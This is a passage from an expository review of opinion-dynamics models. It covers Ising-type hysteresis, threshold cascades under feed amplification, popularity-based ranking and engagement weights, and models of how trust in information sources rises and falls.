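The solutions can be found on a graph with the current average on the horizontal axis and the average of the new answers on the vertical axis. The right side of the equation is an S-shaped curve, the left side is a straight diagonal line, and opinion stays constant where they cross. Without media pressure, the curve passes through the centre with slope $K$. If $K$ is below 1, the curve is flatter than the line and crosses it only at the centre, which represents an even split. If $K$ is above 1, the curve starts out steeper than the line but has to level off because no average can exceed 1, so it crosses the line again on each side. The even split is then unstable, and any small lead grows until opinion reaches one of the outer crossings.

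Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, brought the same structure into economics. Their agents choose between two options and benefit from conforming. If the unexplained part of their preferences follows a logistic distribution, the result is the equation above. *Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* points out that other distributions also allow several resting points, so the effect does not depend on that equation.

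### Around the loop

Suppose that $K$ is above 1, most people say no, and a source starts pushing for yes. The pressure shifts the S-shaped curve to the left. The crossing at the no majority and the unstable crossing move towards each other, meet and disappear. At the moment they meet, the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope:

$$K(1-m^2) = 1$$

The size of the no majority's lead at that moment, $m_s$, and the pressure needed to get there, $H_s$, are therefore

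$$m_s = \sqrt{1-\frac1K}, \qquad H_s = K m_s - \operatorname{artanh}(m_s)$$

| Imitation $K$ | Majority without pressure | Majority just before it flips | Pressure needed, $H_s$ | Chance that the same pressure makes an isolated person say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 70% | 0.056 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 79% | 0.208 | 60% |
| 2 | 98% | 85% | 0.533 | 74% |

At $K = 1.2$, the loop begins with 83 percent saying no. As the pressure rises to 0.056, the no majority shrinks to 70 percent. With slightly more pressure it collapses, and 87 percent end up saying yes. When the pressure is removed, the yes majority falls only to 83 percent. An opposing source must reach a strength of 0.056 before the yes majority collapses. With no pressure, the population can therefore be 83 percent yes or 83 percent no, depending on what happened earlier.

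If $K$ is 0.8, the same pressure of 0.056 raises an evenly split population to about 63 percent yes. Imitation amplifies the effect, since this pressure would raise isolated people to only 53 percent, but the population returns to an even split once the pressure stops.

A campaign must also last long enough to bring opinion past an even split. If the source stops before then, the old majority recovers. At $K = 1.2$, reaching that point takes about 70 rounds at a pressure of 0.06 and about 13 at a pressure of 0.1, where a round is the time in which each person reconsiders once on average.

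Now suppose that everyone, instead of being neutral, has a private lean towards no that would make an isolated person say no 55 percent of the time, equivalent to a constant pressure of −0.1. At $K = 1.5$, the source needs a strength of about 0.31 to overcome both the lean and the majority. After the source stops, about 90 percent continue to say yes, because the lean is weaker than the 0.208 needed to flip them back. Preference capture therefore persists without a source to maintain it. At $K = 1.2$, the same lean exceeds the threshold of 0.056, and the population returns to no. A shift can therefore outlast its cause only if people's own inclination to reverse it is weak compared with imitation.

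People may also express opinions they don't hold. In *Metastable opinion dynamics with hidden preferences*, Baldassarri, Jacquier and Zocca (2026) give each person a private preference that never changes and a public answer that depends on both that preference and the answers of neighbours. Social pressure can then keep public answers out of line with private preferences for a very long time. They note that the Friedkin-Johnsen rule cannot produce such long-lived states, because its averaging always draws opinions towards a single resting point. In their model, the source could change people's public answers without changing their private preferences, and a survey of public answers would not show that the preferences had stayed the same.

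On a real network, people have different contacts, so a single $K$ can't describe everyone. Lynn and Lee prove that the same change from one stable state to two occurs if everyone influences everyone else, directly or through a chain of other people. The threshold depends on the network's overall pattern of influence. They also find that an advertiser with a fixed budget should target the people who influence many others when imitation is weak, and the people whom others influence least when it is strong. However, when several outcomes are possible, their method assumes the one most favourable to the advertiser, so it doesn't show how to overturn a hostile majority.

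### People who differ, and the evidence from applause

In the mean-field equation everyone has the same tendencies. Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, give each person a permanent lean $\phi_i$ of their own. A person says yes if

$$\phi_i + F + J m > 0$$

where $F$ is an outside influence common to everyone, such as prices, technology or news, and $J$ is the strength of imitation. This is the random-field Ising model, so called because the leans vary at random across the population.

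As $F$ slowly rises, the keenest people say yes first, which makes yes more attractive to the next keenest. If imitation is weak compared with the variation between people, opinion changes smoothly, although faster than it would among people who ignored each other. Above a critical strength, opinion jumps and has a hysteresis loop. Michard and Bouchaud give this critical strength as

$$J_c = A\,\sigma$$

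where $\sigma$ is the spread of the leans and $A$ depends on their distribution and on the network. For a normal distribution and a population in which everyone responds to the average, $A$ is about 1.25. A varied population is thus harder to tip as a block.

To test the model, they derived how the speed of a change should vary between populations. Just below the critical strength, the fastest rate of change, $h$, and the width of the period of fast change, $w$, should follow

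$$h \propto w^{-2/3}$$

A peak eight times narrower should therefore be four times as high. Without imitation, it would be eight times as high, because the exponent would be 1. They compared this prediction with three sets of data:

- Birth rates fell in 12 European countries between 1950 and 2000, abruptly in West Germany and gradually in Portugal.
- Mobile phone use rose in five European countries between 1994 and 2003.
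- Applause died away in 17 usable recordings from a Paris concert studio, with audiences of about 1,000.

The estimated exponent for applause is 0.64. The paper's abstract gives 0.62 for births and 0.71 for phones, but its detailed analysis reverses these two values. All three estimates are close to 2/3. A fourth data set, on crime in US states, was not useful because the states were too similar.

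These results are some evidence that people imitate one another, but very weak evidence that media pressure causes hysteresis. Michard and Bouchaud assumed that the outside influence changed smoothly, and did not measure media pressure in any of the three cases. They interpret the data on births and phones as lying below the critical strength of imitation, where the model has no hysteresis loop. Some applause stopped within about a second, as the model predicts for strong imitation, but to show hysteresis, someone would also have to reverse the influence and see whether it had to go back past the point where people first changed before they changed back. The samples are also small and noisy, as Michard and Bouchaud acknowledge.

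Ordinary opinion data may not settle the question either. Holehouse and Pollitt (2021), in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, simulated a population with two possible majorities and tried to estimate the model's settings from the simulated history. When the history stayed near one majority, their estimates were badly wrong even with long records. If a country's majority opinion on an issue has never changed, its history therefore provides little evidence about what would change that opinion or whether it would later change back.

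### What removes the loop

Noise is everything else that makes people change their minds, such as chance events and personal experience. Both $K$ and $H$ measure influence relative to noise, so doubling the noise halves both. If a population starts with $K = 1.5$, its $K$ then drops to 0.75 and it loses its loop. Economists describe the absence of noise as rationality, and Holehouse and Pollitt find that more rational agents are more likely to become locked into the worse of two options. If agents are altruistic and care about everyone's payoff as much as their own, they behave as if imitation were twice as strong, so they agree more closely but also get locked in more easily.

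In a finite population, chance eventually flips even a settled majority. Holehouse and Pollitt calculated that for 50 people with $K = 1.5$ and a slight pressure of 0.025 towards one side, the starting opinions stop mattering after about 1,289 rounds. This time grows exponentially with the number of people, so chance can undo a bad consensus in a committee but not, in any realistic time, in a country where everyone responds to the national average. In this example, another 50 people would multiply the time by roughly 100, and 1,000 people would need more than $10^{40}$ rounds.

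Real populations consist of smaller communities, which may flip one at a time. Baldassarri, Gallo and colleagues (2022), in *Ising model on clustered networks*, study two tightly knit communities with weak links between them. Without an outside campaign, a change of opinion is hardest to continue when half of one community has switched and the other community has not begun. The time a reversal takes still grows exponentially with the resistance it has to overcome, so splitting a population into communities does not make a reversal quick.

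People's tendency to keep their existing positions can make a temporary shift look permanent. Achitouv, Chavalarias and Lahoche (2026), in *Inferring the microscopic mechanisms of opinion dynamics using a kinetic Ising model*, fitted Ising-type rules to 165,400 Twitter accounts in the 2022 climate debate. They inferred each account's side from its retweets and estimated how far its next position depended on its contacts, a general bias and its own previous position. Leaving out the previous position made imitation look stronger than it was, because most people have like-minded contacts. An analyst who made this mistake could misread individual inertia as hysteresis.

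Between July and September, about 1.3 percent of accounts changed sides each week. If everyone changed sides at that rate regardless of what others thought, a majority would take about six months to lose half its lead. A study that followed people for three months after a campaign could not easily distinguish this slow recovery from a real loop, and Achitouv and colleagues did not test for a loop.

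Their data also show how average opinion can shift even when few people change sides. Accounts that accepted climate science were in the majority early in the year, but by the summer the two sides were about equal. Yet among accounts present in both periods, those that denied climate change were more likely to switch than those that accepted it. The balance still moved toward denial because 46,200 of the 77,400 new accounts were on the denialist side and these newcomers rarely changed their minds, so such a shift lasts as long as they stay.

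### A shift that spreads to another issue

People often want their opinions on related issues to fit together. *Interplay between consensus and coherence in a model of interacting opinions* (Battiston, Cairoli and colleagues, 2015) gives each person a yes-or-no opinion on each of two issues, with different contacts and separate media pressure for each issue. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much weight people put on giving the same answer to both.

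Suppose the media push for yes on the first issue with strength 5 and for no on the second with strength 3. At first, people follow the media on both issues. In Battiston and colleagues' networks, people have six contacts per issue on average, and the least connected have three. On the second issue, a person with three contacts faces a push of 6 towards no, 3 from contacts and 3 from the media. When $\gamma$, the strength of people's wish for consistency, rises past 6, it outweighs this push. The least connected people switch to yes, others follow, and soon everyone says yes to both.

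Lowering $\gamma$ to 5 does not reverse the change. The three contacts now say yes and cancel out the media's push for no, so even a slight preference for consistency keeps the person at yes. The second issue returns to no only when $\gamma$ falls below zero, which means that people prefer to give different answers on the two issues. The stronger campaign on the first issue has therefore also changed opinion on the second, despite the media's pressure there.

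The loop runs from 0 to 6 in this example. If the media push on the second issue had a strength of 1 instead of 3, the loop would run from −2 to 4. Battiston and colleagues find that media pressure shifts the loop without changing its width, which depends on the average number of contacts. They trace the loop by changing the weight on consistency while holding media pressure constant, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a campaign ends. As in the single-issue models, enough noise removes the loop. When people differ in how much they care about consistency, the change is gradual, and the media can produce partial agreement instead of winning everyone over at once.

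## When does amplified exposure set off a cascade?

In the Ising-type models, imitation sustains a large majority. New behaviour usually starts with a few people, and how far it spreads depends on how many adopters each other person needs to see before joining them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a person's threshold. A feed that makes adopters look more common than they are can make people reach their thresholds sooner.

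### A chain of thresholds

*Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) explains Granovetter's model with ten people who can all see one another. Suppose their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 adopts unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to adopt, and so on until all ten have adopted. Now suppose instead that five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, so the average threshold is still 4.5. The first five adopt at once, but the others never do because they need nine adopters.

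A single person's threshold can determine whether adoption spreads. If the person with threshold 1 in the first group had a threshold of 2 instead, adoption would stop after one person. A feed that made each adopter look like two would restart it. The first adopter would look like two, so the two people with a threshold of 2 would adopt, bringing the total to three. Those three would look like six, and soon all ten would have adopted.

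Duncan Watts applied thresholds to a network, where people see only their own contacts and adopt a behaviour once a large enough share of them have. Someone with a threshold of 20 percent follows a single adopter if they have five contacts, but needs two adopters if they have six. One adopter can therefore set off a population-wide cascade only within a range of network densities that Harris and Topaz call a cascade window. In a very sparse network, people have too few connections for the behaviour to spread widely, and in a very dense one, a single adopter is too small a share of anyone's contacts to meet their threshold.

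### A feed that multiplies adopters

Let $r$ be the share of a large population that has adopted, and $F(x)$ the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or less. If everyone sees the true share, adoption stops changing when $r = F(r)$. If a feed multiplies the visible share by a factor $A$, up to a maximum of 100 percent, the condition becomes

$$r = F(A\,r)$$

This has the same effect as dividing everyone's threshold by $A$.

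As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from any real feed, suppose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.10. About 0.6 percent of people then have thresholds of zero or below and adopt without seeing anyone else do so. Starting from them, adoption settles at these levels:

| Amplification $A$ | Share who adopt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
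| 1.5 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 2.2 | 1.5% |
| 2.3 | nearly 100% |

The low resting point disappears when $A$ reaches about 2.24, where the curve $F(Ar)$ just touches the line $r$ at $r \approx 1.8$ percent. An observer who saw adoption rise from 0.8 to 1.5 percent as amplification more than doubled would have little reason to expect a slight further increase in amplification to set off a cascade.

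Removing the amplification afterwards does not bring adoption back down, which is another instance of hysteresis. At $A = 1$, adoption keeps growing by itself once it is above about 14 percent, so the feed needs to amplify only until then. If people also drop the behaviour when they see too few adopters, the feed can cause a collapse only by cutting $A$ below about 0.42, which means hiding more than half of the adopters. Even then a collapse may not follow, because people may not leave in response to what others do. Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018), in *Complex Contagions*, describe a study of Skype in which people joined in proportion to the share of their contacts who had joined, but left without any visible influence from others.

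The critical value of $A$ depends heavily on the few people with the lowest thresholds. If the standard deviation of thresholds is 0.08 instead of 0.10, the critical value rises from 2.24 to about 10. If the standard deviation is just above 0.122, nearly everyone adopts without amplification. Nobody could predict a cascade from the average threshold, and estimating the lower end of the distribution precisely enough to predict one would be difficult.

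The example also assumes that people respond to the popularity they see, whether or not it is real. D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues tested this in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) by attaching random numbers of likes and shares to news articles. They asked 204 Americans to pick one of ten articles on each of four topics. The articles with the most displayed likes received 21 percent of clicks, and those with the fewest received 7.2 percent. This is decent evidence that displayed popularity redirects attention. However, the researchers exaggerated the differences between the counts and required everyone to click on something, so the experiment does not show that likes make people adopt a behaviour they would otherwise avoid.

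### Why distant contacts can help or hinder

Simple contagion, such as the spread of a disease or a piece of news, can happen through a single contact. Complex contagion is the spread of a behaviour that people adopt only after seeing it in several others. Guilbeault and colleagues give several reasons why people might wait. For example, a fax machine is useless until other people have one, and doctors hesitate to use an approved technology until they have watched several colleagues use it.

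Granovetter argued in 1973 that casual acquaintances spread things further than close friends do, because they link groups that otherwise have no contact. In 2007, Damon Centola and Michael Macy showed that this can fail for complex contagion, in which a person adopts a behaviour only after more than one contact has. Suppose people stand in a large circle, each knows the two nearest people on either side, and each adopts a behaviour once two contacts have. Two neighbours, Ana and Ben, have already adopted it. Carl, who stands next to Ben, knows them both and adopts it. The person after Carl knows Ben and Carl and adopts it too, and the behaviour spreads round the circle in both directions.

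If Ana's link to Carl is replaced with a link to a stranger on the far side of the circle, the stranger has only one adopting contact and doesn't adopt. Carl now has only one adopting contact too, so the behaviour stops spreading on his side. A similar change on the other side, with a different stranger, stops it completely. If one adopting contact were enough, both strangers would adopt immediately and start spreading the behaviour in their own parts of the circle.

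This argument depends on the assumption that nobody adopts after a single exposure. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) relaxes that assumption. In its model, each exposure leads to adoption with probability $p_1$ until a person has met a set number of different adopters, and with a higher probability $p_2$ from then on. Even when $p_1$ is small, some strangers at the end of long links adopt, and each can start a new local spread. The trade-off is between the extra reinforcement from clustered links and the wider reach of random ones.

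Wan and colleagues simulated clustered and random networks across the possible values of $p_1$ and $p_2$. Clustered networks beat random ones by a 5 percent margin in at most 22 percent of cases, mostly those where $p_1$ is near 0 and $p_2$ is near 1. Their advantage shrinks if people remain influential for longer or have more contacts. Real behaviours may not be spread evenly across these values, so the simulations don't show how often clustering helps in practice.

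Using a complex contagion model to choose which farmers to train seemed to help in a trial that Guilbeault and colleagues describe. Researchers in Malawi trained a few farmers per village in a planting method that raises maize yields. In 45 percent of the villages where local experts chose the trainees, the method had not spread at all after three years. Villages where researchers used the model to choose them were 56 percent more likely to take up the method.

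Social media sites change the balance between clustered and distant links when they suggest contacts. Komander, Cerquides and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Link Recommendations as a Network Growth Mechanism*, simulated growing networks with several kinds of recommender. Most had modest effects on simple contagion. Recommenders that favoured similar people or friends of friends affected complex contagion much more. It spread well when these recommendations were moderately strong, but its spread fell sharply when they were very strong. A likely reason is that some extra clustering provides reinforcement, but too much leaves few links to carry the behaviour between clusters.

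Turning off a link recommender may not restore the earlier pattern of spread. In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), the effects on the network persisted after recommendations stopped, partly because the links already formed influenced which links people made next.

### Ranking by popularity

Many feeds also rank content by how many people have clicked on it. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, show that this can favour the side that publishes less. Their model has two classes of item, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources. Some users prefer one class, some prefer the other, and the rest are indifferent and click mainly on whatever is near the top. If a class has few items, the users who prefer it concentrate their clicks on those few, which rise to the top and then get clicks from the indifferent users as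 well.

In an experiment to test this, 786 people each chose one of 20 pictures of cats or dogs. The dog pictures started at the bottom of the list.

| Dog pictures among the 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, ranked by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

With popularity ranking, three dog pictures together attracted more clicks than 17 did. The figure for eight pictures is probably high because that group happened to include more dog lovers. Each ranking also developed only once, with about 100 people, and chance early clicks can affect the outcome because higher-ranked pictures attract more clicks. However, simulations based on the participants' measured preferences produced the same overall pattern. Germano and colleagues infer that regulators who ban some sources of fake news could increase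 the total traffic to those that remain.

Platforms also count likes and shares. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a platform that gives these extra weight. In the model, this raises engagement but also misinformation and polarization, because people with extreme views like and share more than moderates do. They suggest an "engagement tax" on these interactions, which would make weighting them heavily less profitable for a platform.

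D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a similar ranking on real people. In a first experiment, readers with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent for other readers. Suppose a click adds 1 point to an article's popularity and a like or share adds 100 more. A click from a reader who likes or shares half of the time then adds 51 points on average, and one from a reader who does so 35 percent of the time adds 36. Extreme readers thus have about 1.4 times as much influence on the ranking per click, and the articles they choose rise to where less extreme readers on the same side will see them.

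The second experiment had 1,534 participants and compared two rankings. One counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other gave likes and shares the 100-point bonus and kept separate lists for left, centre and right. Under the second ranking, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones.

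The experiment changed the bonus and the personalisation together, so it cannot separate their effects, although simulations suggest that personalisation did more to polarise what people read. Each combination of topic and ranking had only three runs, so the reported significance comes from clicks within runs, which influence one another. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people chose to read but did not test whether the reading changed their opinions.

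### Changing the weights on X

Ranking posts by engagement requires a weight for each type of reaction. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in 2023. The system predicts the probability of each reaction to a post, multiplies it by that reaction's weight, and adds up the results. The weight is 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counts as much as 27 expected likes.

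A post with a 2 percent chance of a reply and a 10 percent chance of a like scores 0.32, while a post with a 0.5 percent chance of a reply and a 40 percent chance of a like scores 0.27. If the weight of a reply fell to 5, the scores would be 0.15 and 0.225, and the second post would rank higher.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt this ranking and calibrated it on 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. Posts linking to unreliable sites drew fewer replies and more retweets than posts linking to mainstream news with the same total engagement. Of the 2,083 sets of weights Li and Gao tried, about 74 percent shifted exposure towards the unreliable sites, compared with X's 2023 weights. Counting only replies and quotes shifted exposure slightly away from them. The new weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5 but hardly changed the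 order of posts in the simulation, presumably because posts that attract one kind of reaction usually attract the others.

Changing the formula worked better than changing the weights. Li and Gao lowered the overall score of any post predicted to draw few replies and quotes. This cut unreliable posts' share of exposure by up to about 8 percent, while the most prominent posts stayed almost the same.

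These results concern reach more than contagion. In the simulation, engagement rises in proportion to exposure and users don't react to what other users have done, so a small change in the weights can't set off a cascade. In a threshold model, where users adopt once enough others have, a small change could set one off, but only if adoption was already close to a tipping point, as it is between 2.2 and 2.3 in the earlier table.

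### Recognising complex contagion in data

Suppose a feed shows a post to 20 percent of people with one friend who liked it and to 60 percent of people with two. Everyone who sees the post has a 10 percent chance of liking it, however many friends did. Then 2 percent of the first group and 6 percent of the second will like it. If each friend independently gave a person a 2 percent chance of liking the post, the rate in the second group would be just under 4 percent. An analyst who cannot tell who saw the post would therefore conclude that friends reinforce one another, even though the feed's ranking caused the entire difference between the groups.

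People also befriend others like themselves, so friends may like the same post without any influence between them. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, faced both problems in data on about 290,000 users of the Russian network VKontakte and 308 local news posts. Among users whose friends had not liked a post, those with more friends of friends who had liked it were more likely to like it themselves. This could be indirect influence, or it could be that posts liked by many friends of friends are usually popular in general and the platform shows popular posts more often. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov could not separate these explanations because they could not see users' feeds.

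The number of adopting friends may also be the wrong measure. Ugander and colleagues studied people whose friends had invited them to join Facebook in *Structural Diversity in Social Contagion* (2012). The number of separate social circles the invitations came from predicted joining better than the number of inviting friends did. After accounting for circles, having more inviting friends generally predicted a lower chance of joining. Five colleagues from one office may count as little more than one piece of evidence. If so, a feed that shows someone the same behaviour in many similar people amplifies it less than the number of adopters suggests.

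Kozitsin and Proskurnikov describe an experiment in which researchers used coordinated Twitter bots to control exposure, and complex contagion explained the results better than simple contagion did. In a country-scale field experiment, exposure to several active peers raised adoption above the level expected if each exposure acted independently. These results give good reason to think that reinforcement occurs for at least some behaviours. However, the critical amplification depends on how much thresholds vary between people, which cannot be determined from an average effect.

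## How does trust in a dominant source rise and fall?

Most of the models so far fix the weight that people give a source, however often it misleads them. Real people can learn to listen less, and this can change the outcome a great deal. With anchoring of 0.05, cutting a source's share of attention from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers its long-run weight from 0.66 to 0.16. Even without anchoring, a source whose share shrinks fast enough no longer brings everyone to its position. If the share starts at 10 percent and halves at every step, the fraction of the gap that remains is

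$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots \approx 0.81$$

The source closes only 19 percent of the gap, however long it continues.

The effect of trust depends on how people decide whom to trust. They might judge a source by how accurate its claims prove when checked, how well it agrees with their own views, or whether others trust it. The way they decide affects whether a source can use a good reputation to get misleading claims believed, and how it can regain lost trust.

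### Counting checked claims

Suppose a source is right with some fixed probability, and a reader starts out thinking that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After checking $n$ claims and finding $k$ of them correct, a reader who follows Bayes' rule expects the source's reliability to be

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With 95 correct claims out of 100, this is 96/102, or about 0.94.

When a source with a long record of correct claims starts to lie, readers lose trust in it slowly. If the next ten checked claims are all false, a reader's estimate of the source's reliability falls only from 0.94 to 0.86, and it takes 90 false claims in a row to bring it down to 0.5. Recovery is much slower, taking 1,440 correct claims in a row to return to 0.94. Readers who give more weight to recent claims both lose and regain trust faster.

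The count covers only claims that readers can check, such as election results and quoted figures. Readers may apply the same 0.94 to claims they cannot check, such as what would have happened under a different government. A source that is careful with checkable claims can therefore mislead readers about the rest without losing their trust.

### Managing a public score

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies a sender who takes advantage of incomplete checking. In its example, a platform publishes a credibility score between 0 and 1 for a seller of refurbished phones. When a phone is bad, the seller can admit it and lose the sale, or describe it as good. An admission raises the score and a detected lie lowers it. Undetected lies and true descriptions of good phones leave it unchanged. This rule is stricter than the Bayesian count, which also raises a source's score when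 it tells the truth without giving anything up.

If the seller lies about a share $u$ of the bad phones and others detect each lie with probability $\gamma$, the score settles around

$$\frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}$$

If people detect every lie, this score equals the seller's true honesty, $1-u$. If they detect only three lies in ten, a seller who misrepresents half of the bad phones scores 0.77. If they detect one in ten, a seller can misrepresent 39 percent of the bad phones and still score 0.94.

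Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when a seller's credibility score adjusts slowly, repeatedly building up a reputation and exploiting it earns no more than staying at the best single level of credibility. Honest admissions always rebuild the score, but a cycle that ends with the same credibility it began with has gained nothing. In their default case, 30 percent of phones are good, buyers lose as much from a bad phone as they gain from a good one, and people detect 30 percent of lies. The most profitable policy is to lie about half of the bad phones and keep the score at 0.77. If people detected 90 percent of lies, the seller would still lie about 37 percent of the bad phones.

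Buyers who know the detection rate can correct for undetected lies, which removes the entire gain from managing the score. In the default case, the share of periods with a sale falls from 42 percent to 30 percent. But if buyers stand to gain more from a good phone than they lose from a bad one, they will buy despite the risk, and the seller still does best by always lying.

In simulations, cycling between honesty and deception benefits a source when switching carries a penalty or when demand is seasonal. A broadcaster that cares mainly about elections would presumably face seasonal demand, giving it a reason to save its credibility for the campaign.

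### Trusting whoever agrees

People who cannot check a claim may compare it with their own reasoning. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model readers who never learn the truth but see, issue after issue, how well a source's reports match their own conclusions. A reader's reasoning has accuracy $\alpha$, its correlation with the truth, and bias $\beta$, its correlation with the conservative position on each issue after accounting for the truth. A source's accuracy $A$ and bias $B$ are defined in the same way.

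The correlation between the reader's conclusions and the source's reports is $\alpha A + \beta B$. Readers believe that their own reasoning is unbiased, so they attribute all of this agreement to the source's accuracy. They divide it by $\alpha$, which gives

$$\text{trust} = A + \frac{\beta B}{\alpha}$$

A small bias has a large effect when $\alpha$ is small, because people who know that their own reasoning is poor treat even weak agreement as strong evidence. The formula gives these values for two readers with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a bias of 0.15 in opposite directions:

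| Source | Actual accuracy | Bias | Conservative reader's trust | Liberal reader's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Conservative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Liberal | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

Both readers prefer the partisan source on their own side to the more accurate neutral one. Seeing all the sources may not help, because the readers still judge them with the same biased reasoning. Readers who are unsure how good that reasoning is can also become overconfident in it. If everyone reads one unbiased source instead, disagreement is generally small.

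Slanted reports therefore don't reduce trust in a source among people who share its bias. If a neutral source turned conservative, it would become less accurate, yet the conservative reader would eventually trust it more. The liberal reader would trust it less, and the source could regain that trust only by dropping the slant. Gentzkow and colleagues keep each source's accuracy and bias constant, so their model doesn't show how quickly trust would rise or fall after such a change.

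These models also assume that a source does not influence the reasoning people use to judge it. This is a strong assumption for a dominant source. If years of listening to the source have shaped how people reason, they will agree with it partly because of that influence, but still count their agreement as evidence that it is accurate.

### Confidence bounds that grow and shrink

Bounded-confidence models can include a similar rule. In Li, Luo and Porter (2023), *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, each pair of connected people has its own bound $c$, which changes whenever they interact:

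$$c \to \begin{cases} c + \eta\,(1-c) & \text{if their opinions differ by less than } c \\ \delta\,c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ sets how fast the bound grows after a compromise, and $\delta$, which is below 1, sets how fast it shrinks after a failed conversation. Li and colleagues prove that every bound ends up at 0 or 1, so the two people in each pair either ignore each other or are open to any opinion the other holds. In their simulations, populations with changing bounds had fewer large opinion groups than populations with fixed bounds, but took longer to settle.

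Li and colleagues do not include a dominant source, but their rule can be applied to one. Suppose a person at 0.5 has a bound of 0.3 and moves a fifth of the way towards any message within it, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. If the source opens with 0.9, the message is out of range and cuts the bound to 0.15. If it opens with 0.7 instead, the person moves to 0.54 and the bound widens to 0.37. The gap to 0.9 is now 0.36, so a message at 0.9 would be within range next. With a fixed bound of 0.3, the source would first have to move the person closer.

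After 19 accepted messages, the bound is above 0.9, and the person will accept almost any claim. Misleading claims then don't reduce trust, because each one the person accepts widens the bound further. After two rejected messages, by contrast, the bound is 0.075, and it grows again only if the source sends a message within 0.075 of the person's current opinion.

### Borrowing other people's judgement

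A reader may also judge sources by who trusts whom. In Fenoaltea and Lage-Castellanos (2023), *Opinion formation by belief propagation*, an observer knows whether one source is reliable and infers the reliability of the rest from ties of trust and distrust between sources. A source that a reliable source trusts is probably reliable too, and one it distrusts is probably unreliable. The observer misreads each tie with some probability, called the noise.

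Errors build up along a chain of ties. With 10 percent noise, the observer is right about a source one tie away 90 percent of the time, but about a source five ties away only 66 percent. Combining several chains helps, but Fenoaltea and Lage-Castellanos find that the observer can learn nothing about the sources above a critical noise level, and that below it the accuracy of rules that use only local information still falls as the network grows.

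The observer's conclusions also depend on the source they start from. If they wrongly believe that source is reliable, they will label every reliable source unreliable and every unreliable source reliable, even with no noise, and the pattern of ties will not reveal the mistake. A dominant source that people already use as their reference point can therefore discredit accurate rivals by attacking them. Under this rule, its own misleading claims reduce trust in it only if other sources that people believe turn against it, and trust recovers when those sources vouch for it again.

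Another social cue is how certain someone seems. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulate people who repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain rewards. These people learn from their own results and from their neighbours', giving more weight to neighbours whose decisions were quick and clear-cut. Moderate social influence helped groups find the better option sooner, but strong influence could lock them into the worse one after a few early, confident mistakes. Confidence also changed how people learned from their own rewards, which counteracted the errors. A source that faked confidence would gain influence without being more accurate, though the model doesn't include one.

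### Trusting and distrusting the same source

People can respect a source's expertise while doubting its motives. Masoumi, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Regimes of Influence under Trust-Distrust Gating*, therefore give each relationship a level of trust $\tau$ and a separate level of distrust $d$, both between 0 and 1. From these they calculate

$$\text{net trust} = \tau - d, \qquad \text{conflict} = \tau + d - 1$$

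A source with trust 0.9 and distrust 0.5 has the same net trust, 0.4, as one with trust 0.5 and distrust 0.1. Its conflict is 0.4 instead of −0.4. People listen to a source only if net trust is high enough and conflict is low enough, and these two requirements define four regimes:

| Regime | Net trust required | Conflict tolerated | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | Low | High | Most ties stay active and people reach consensus |
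| Evaluative | High | High | Prominent people gain influence |
| Friction-averse | Low | Low | Prominent people can lose influence |
| Guarded | High | Low | Few ties remain and the population may split |

In simulations of prominent people, Masoumi and colleagues gave the most extreme opinions on one side to the best-connected agents and made others trust well-connected agents more. The final consensus moved towards those agents' opinions in the evaluative regime, but to the other side of neutral in the friction-averse regime. This reversal disappeared when trust and distrust were almost exact opposites, or when the researchers filtered ties by net trust alone.

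This result depends largely on how the model defines conflict. If distrust stays at 0.5 while trust rises from 0.5 to 0.9, conflict rises from 0 to 0.4, so a friction-averse person may stop listening to a source because they trust it more. That seems plausible for a source that people have strong mixed feelings about, but less so as a general rule. Masoumi and colleagues found a similar contrast when they ran the same model on a network of Bitcoin traders and a Twitter network of US state legislators, but they did not observe anyone in those networks changing their mind.

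Trust and distrust are also constant in this model, so it has no rule for how trust is lost or regained. It does suggest that low trust and high distrust might need different remedies. Suppose a scandal raises distrust from 0.1 to 0.5 while trust stays at 0.9. An evaluative audience may keep listening, but a friction-averse one may leave. The source would have to reduce distrust directly, because more praise for its expertise would only add to the conflict between trust and distrust.

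### When trust restrains a source and when it entrenches it

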